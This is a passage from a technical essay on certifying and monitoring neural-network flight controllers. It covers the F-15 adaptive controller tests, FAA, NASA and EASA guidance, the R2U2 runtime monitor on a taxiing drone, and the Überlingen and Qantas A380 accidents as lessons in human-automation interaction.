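The flight tests evaluated the controller, not the accuracy of the band. Larson and colleagues describe a test at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet in which the left stabilator, a movable tail surface, locked in position 7.5 seconds into a maneuver. The flight computers imposed this simulated failure and could remove it. The team then fed the pilot's recorded movements into the simulator and compared the results. The aircraft's motion matched the simulation very well, as did the network's outputs, except for the yaw signal, which was very small.

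This is good evidence that the simulator could predict the controller's behavior after that failure. The network was active in both the flight and the simulation, so comparing them cannot show how much the network helped.

The team also had to protect the aircraft from the network, which ran on a single processor with no backup. In one simulation, the network suddenly commanded a full pitch-up. A monitor switched to the conventional controls when the load reached 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the load to about 10.5 g. The team added a limiter that restricts how long a command can keep changing rapidly in one direction, and this held the peak to about 2.3 g. In a few simulations of severe failures, the limiter was too strict and disconnected the network almost immediately. Because the limiter used the commands' rate of change and not an estimate of confidence, it could catch a dangerous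 command even if the network had settled on it with a narrow confidence band.

### What certification asks for in 2026

None of this work led directly to certified learning controllers. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not certified any adaptive flight controller for civil airspace. Jacklin listed 25 requirements drawn from the DO-178B software standard and judged only six to be harder for adaptive systems. But those six included defining the requirements and designing the tests, on which much of the other evidence depends.

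In *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (2016), a study sponsored by the FAA, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues found that civil aviation still did not use adaptive systems. They identified a basic conflict between these systems and safety assurance, which assumes that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behavior before operation.

More recent guidance, including the 2024 NASA recommendations that Schumann co-wrote, has made progress largely by starting with networks that are trained in advance and do not change in use. Agogino and colleagues ask mainly for evidence that the network generalizes, meaning that it performs as required on inputs it did not encounter in training, and that it is robust, meaning that limited changes to its inputs do not disrupt its intended behavior.

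Engineers estimate generalization by comparing the network's performance on its training data with its performance on separate test data. Agogino and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison after converting the network into the form that will run on the aircraft, because the conversion can change its behavior. The data must also be accurate, complete and representative of the conditions in which the network will operate.

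That last requirement would be very hard for the F-15 network to meet. Engineers wanted it to learn in flight because they could not list every kind of damage beforehand. Agogino and colleagues describe a more cautious way to update a network, in which data collected in service is used to train a new fixed network on the ground, which then replaces the old one. Engineers can check each version before it flies. This would suit gradual changes, such as wear, but not sudden failures in flight, such as a jammed rudder.

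The FAA's position also depends on whether a system continues to learn. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned AI", which stays fixed in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps adapting. The agency warns that continued learning may degrade performance and weaken the original case for safety, according to *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. It plans to proceed incrementally and use existing regulations where possible, according to its 2024 slides.

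The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. They cover AI that assists people or works with them, and apply to supervised and unsupervised learning (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

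EASA wants evidence similar to NASA's. In a paper for an aviation conference in September, EASA (2026) suggested that regulators ask how developers selected and labeled their data, how they checked generalization and robustness, and how they would detect declining performance after deployment. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and how heavily people rely on the system.

The same paper accepts a version of Schumann's argument about untrusted components. An AI tool may not need to be qualified if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without such a check. This rule helps with tools that write code or analyze data on the ground, but is much harder to apply to a network that issues new flight commands many times a second.

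Developers also need to define the conditions in which a network should work. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found that EASA's guidance relied on such definitions without explaining how to write them. They proposed a table format for them and tried it on a collision-avoidance system, where it produced a more detailed definition than earlier attempts.

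An industry standard for machine learning in aircraft is also unfinished. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing the standard, expected to publish it in June 2026 (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target date of 31 December.

EASA's draft guidance of June 2026 includes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The standards groups plan to publish an analysis in June 2027 of what their standard lacks for it. But a network can learn this way in a simulator and then fly with fixed weights, and guidance for that case might not cover a controller like the F-15's, which learns in flight.

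## Monitoring a system in operation and recovering from failure

The F-15 team relied on a monitor to disconnect a learning controller that they could not fully verify. Schumann has worked on more general monitors of this kind, under the name software health management. This means watching a program for faults, diagnosing them and responding before they do serious harm, as engineers have long done in health management for equipment such as engines.

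### How R2U2 works

Schumann and Kristin Yvonne Rozier of Iowa State University are among the developers of the monitor R2U2, the Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit. The name means that it can express useful rules, reaches verdicts quickly and does not disturb the system it monitors. *R2U2* (Rozier, 2024) lists drones, a sounding rocket, the humanoid robot Robonaut2 and NASA's Lunar Gateway among the monitor's applications.

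*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes three stages of monitoring. The first filters the incoming signals and calculates quantities such as their rates of change. The second checks them against rules in temporal logic, which adds expressions like "within five seconds" to ordinary logic. The third estimates the most likely fault using a Bayesian network, a model of how faults cause symptoms.

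Suppose a rule raises an alarm when an aircraft's position error has stayed above 2 meters for 3 seconds. With one reading a second, this takes four high readings in a row. The numbers here are invented:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position error (m) | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Above 2 m? | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
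| Alarm? | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The first deviation is too short to raise the alarm. The second starts at second 4 and raises the alarm at second 7. Waiting prevents false alarms from brief errors, but an error above the limit for two seconds out of every three would never raise an alarm. Engineers can add a second rule to catch this. Schumann and colleagues give the example of allowing at most three short deviations in 20 seconds.

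The alarm does not identify the cause. Suppose the only possible causes are a dirty camera lens and a steering fault, and the two are equally likely given the alarm. A separate detector then reports a dark patch in the image, which it does for 90% of dirty lenses and 5% of steering faults. The odds are now 90 to 5 in favor of a dirty lens, a probability of about 95%. The diagnosis matters because switching to different vision software might help with a dirty lens but not a steering fault.

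### Steering down a runway by camera

In their 2024 study, He and Schumann apply R2U2 to a drone that taxis along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its heading error, the angle between its heading and the centerline. A simple controller uses these estimates to steer. The designers supplied two trained networks, and He and Schumann tested them in a flight simulator.

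Each simulated run took about three minutes, so trying every combination of ten values for each of four conditions would take 10,000 runs, or about three weeks. He and Schumann used a tool called SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) to choose a much smaller set of runs. SYSAI builds a statistical model that predicts a run's result from its conditions, simulates the run that should improve the model most, and updates the model with the result.

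SYSAI favors runs near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. If the aircraft succeeds when it starts 2 meters from the centerline and fails from 10 meters, a run from 6 meters is more informative than one from 1 meter. This approach can miss a small pocket of failures inside a region that the model predicts to be safe. SYSAI can reduce this risk by also choosing runs in regions with few previous runs.

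When He and colleagues varied the starting position and heading in the 2022 study's simulations, only about half the runs stayed within 40 feet of the centerline. Runs that started left of the centerline did better. Performance also fell after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's own shadow appeared on the runway, because the designers had trained the network only on images from 9 a.m.

The first network was accurate overall, with a small bias when the aircraft was left of the centerline. The second did better on the left but made substantial errors far to the right. Either one steered satisfactorily in normal conditions because the controller tolerated their errors. With dirt on the lens, the first network again did better overall but failed when the dirt covered certain parts of the image. The second was less sensitive to where the dirt was.

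### Switching between networks

Schumann and He used these differences to design a form of runtime assurance, in which a monitor replaces an untrusted component with a trusted fallback when the component violates its requirements. Their version tries the other network first and uses the fallback only if neither network meets the requirements. For example, R2U2 would select the first network when the aircraft is far to the right, and the second when dirt covers an area that the first cannot handle. For the fallback, He and colleagues suggest estimating the position from speed and heading, or stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

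A sudden switch could jolt the aircraft. If one network's estimates call for 4 degrees of steering and the other's for 10, the command jumps by 6 degrees. The design therefore phases the old component out gradually, although this means that a component the monitor has just rejected keeps some influence for a little longer. Another rule limits how often the system can switch back and forth.

He and Schumann's simulations covered the networks' accuracy, starting positions, times of day and dirt on the lens. The paper does not describe a run in which R2U2 changed networks or activated the fallback, so it gives no rate of missed problems or false alarms. They list harmful jolts during switching as a subject for future work. The 2022 version also lacked the Bayesian stage and combined its alarms using simple true-or-false conditions.

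### Can a monitor assure an untrusted network?

He and Schumann write that R2U2 provides an assured result that the selected network performs safely, even though the network is unassured. This resembles Schumann's earlier use of a small proof checker to check a large prover's proofs. But a proof checker can examine the whole proof, while R2U2 has to evaluate the network from imperfect signals.

The most important missing signal is the aircraft's true position, so several rules use the network's own estimate instead. One of these rules selects the first network when the aircraft is far to the right, where the second network is least accurate. If the second network is in control and underestimates the distance, the rule may never take effect. Satellite navigation could provide a cross-check, but He and Schumann do not treat its measurements as verified.

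Readings can also be lost. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer note in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) that lost data from drones can cause spurious readings, which engineers handle by tuning the monitor by hand. If the reading at second 6 in the timeline above is lost and the monitor counts it as normal, the alarm comes at second 10 instead of second 7, even if the error stays high.

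The rules themselves may be wrong, as specifications often are. Schumann and colleagues give a formula meant to raise an alarm when a heading error above 10 degrees lasts more than 10 seconds. As printed, it requires the error to stay above 10 degrees until it drops to 8 or less. A steady error of 9 degrees satisfies neither part, so the formula would raise an alarm immediately. This may be only a misprint, but it occurs in a formula just one line long. Another rule, in the 2024 paper, allows the system to operate until 2:30 p.m., half an hour after its performance starts to fall. Aurandt, Rozier and Jones (2025) warn in *R2U2 Playground* that a monitor's effectiveness depends heavily on correct configuration.

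Even a correct alarm may come too late. One of He and colleagues' example rules limits the taxi speed to 5 meters per second. At that speed, a heading error of 10 degrees carries the aircraft sideways at

5 × sin 10° ≈ 0.87 meters per second.

If the alarm takes 10 seconds, an aircraft that started on the centerline has drifted 8.7 meters. The simulations used a 40-foot limit (about 12.2 meters), so the fallback has roughly four seconds to correct the course. The F-15's monitor had the same problem in simulation.

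### Better monitors

Researchers have since made progress on each of these problems. Aurandt, Jones and Rozier rewrote R2U2 in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, to make the monitor itself more trustworthy (*Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*). They wrote proofs for all the logical operators that R2U2 implements directly, and found several errors in earlier versions. One error made a single-slot queue always appear empty, so the monitor could never read the result stored there.

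The team also used a program verifier, Verus, to check the code of 25 operators. Verus found places where a calculation could exceed the largest number the computer can store. By default, Rust's release builds would let the number wrap around, so a huge positive value could become negative and pass a check for values that are too high. The new version caps the result at the largest storable number and sets a warning flag. Verus could not handle some of the code, including decimal arithmetic, and did not cover the compiler that translates the rules. This work gives good reason to trust that R2U2 applies its rules correctly, but it cannot show whether the rules were well chosen.

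A monitor can look ahead to avoid raising alarms too late. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, built such a monitor for a simulated satellite approaching another. It calculates all the states the satellite could reach within a set time and checks whether the mathematical argument for its safety still holds in those states. In tests of one network with 323 starting points, the monitor found violations of that argument in 5 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. The checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, within the 100 milliseconds between control commands.

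The method needs a model of how the satellite moves and limits on what its controller can command. Looking further ahead also covers more states the satellite will never reach, so some warnings may be unnecessary. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fail-safe may still react too late if the system is already close to leaving the safe region.

*Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that switches between several networks and a fallback, an approach that He and Schumann had designed but not tested. The monitor learns which of several controllers is safest for a simulated car in conditions such as heavy rain or a nearby vehicle. If its confidence in all of them is too low, it activates a safe but slower controller.

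In one experiment, the team trained 15 controllers, each on different conditions. Averaging the controllers' outputs broke the safety rules in more than half of the lane-keeping runs and almost 90% of the runs with other cars and pedestrians. When the team used the monitor and accepted a 30% rate of unnecessary switches to the safe controller, these failure rates fell to about 20% and 30%.

This is good evidence that choosing a controller can work better than averaging, but failure in 20% to 30% of runs is far too frequent for an aircraft. The monitor also had trouble distinguishing similar conditions, such as heavy rain at noon and at sunset. Its mathematical guarantee limits only how much worse the monitor can be than the best monitor of the same type. If every available controller is unsafe, safety depends on the fallback.

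### Überlingen

When the fallback is a remote operator, safety also depends on how that person reacts. Schumann told Muehlhauser that predicting human behavior is still a big unsolved problem when people and machines share control. Their main example was the 1 July 2002 collision of two aircraft near Überlingen, in southern Germany, which killed all 71 people on board.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that warns pilots of an imminent collision. The two units coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs while the other descends. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, a Swiss air traffic controller noticed the conflict too late and told the crew of a Tupolev passenger jet to descend. The Tupolev crew then received a TCAS instruction to climb but continued to descend. The crew of the other aircraft, a Boeing cargo jet,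 received a TCAS instruction to descend and followed it. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after that instruction.

The Boeing crew told the controller about their TCAS descent only 13 seconds before the collision. The accident shows that correct TCAS instructions are not enough if a crew also receives a conflicting one from a person. It is not evidence that the TCAS logic was wrong, because the system had given the two crews compatible instructions.

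Schumann blamed several parts of the wider system, and the investigation supports most of these claims. The Tupolev crew did receive conflicting instructions. Swiss air traffic control was understaffed because management had for years tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested. Schumann also said, without giving a source, that the airline had "supposedly" told its pilots to ignore warnings and fly the most profitable route. The BFU does not list this among the causes, but it does blame incomplete and partly contradictory rules about TCAS, including the instructions from the TCAS manufacturer and the airlines.

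Schumann thought a fully automated aircraft might have handled the situation safely, but noted that automation brings other problems. Passengers may refuse to board, and automated vehicles have to share space with people who make unexpected mistakes. Attackers can also send false signals, which could mislead both a monitor and the vehicle it protects.

### The Qantas A380

Schumann's second example was a Qantas Airbus A380 that had an engine failure after leaving Singapore on 4 November 2010. Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB, confirms the main events in *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013). The engine broke apart as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet, and debris caused significant damage. The crew dealt with a "multitude of system failures" and landed safely. Lacagnina reports in *Uncontained Failure* (2013)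 that the debris tore open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring.

Schumann said that the pilots received about 400 messages, some of which contradicted each other or would have been dangerous to follow, and that they could not turn off the engines after landing. He gave no source for these details. The main point does not depend on the exact number, because damage to shared wiring can make many systems report faults at once. Each message may be correct about its own system but still be bad advice for the aircraft as a whole.

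Schumann noted that the crew had time to work through the messages. The crews at Überlingen had less than a minute. A monitor that reports every broken rule could make an emergency harder to manage, which is a good reason for R2U2 to diagnose the likely fault instead of only raising alarms.

### Recovery before the laws of robotics

Schumann thought that engineers would have to solve problems such as how a system should recover from mistakes and failures before discussing properties like the laws of robotics. If an operator makes a mistake, such as an unsafe lane change, the car has to act without frightening the driver into making another. If hardware or software fails, the operator needs a short and correct account of what still works.

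Schumann did not explain why recovery has to come first. A likely reason is that a law against harming people applies to the outcome, which depends on what people do next. A car might brake correctly to avoid one collision but startle its driver into swerving into another. Proving that the car causes no harm would require a model of the driver's reactions, and Schumann considered such modeling an unsolved problem.

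Runtime assurance has the same difficulty. A monitor can check whether a position error exceeds 2 meters, but no sensor measures "harm", so someone would have to translate it into rules about measurable quantities. Each rule would also need a safe fallback. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction, so stopping might break it. A drone that stops while taxiing is usually safe, but not if another aircraft is about to land on the same runway.
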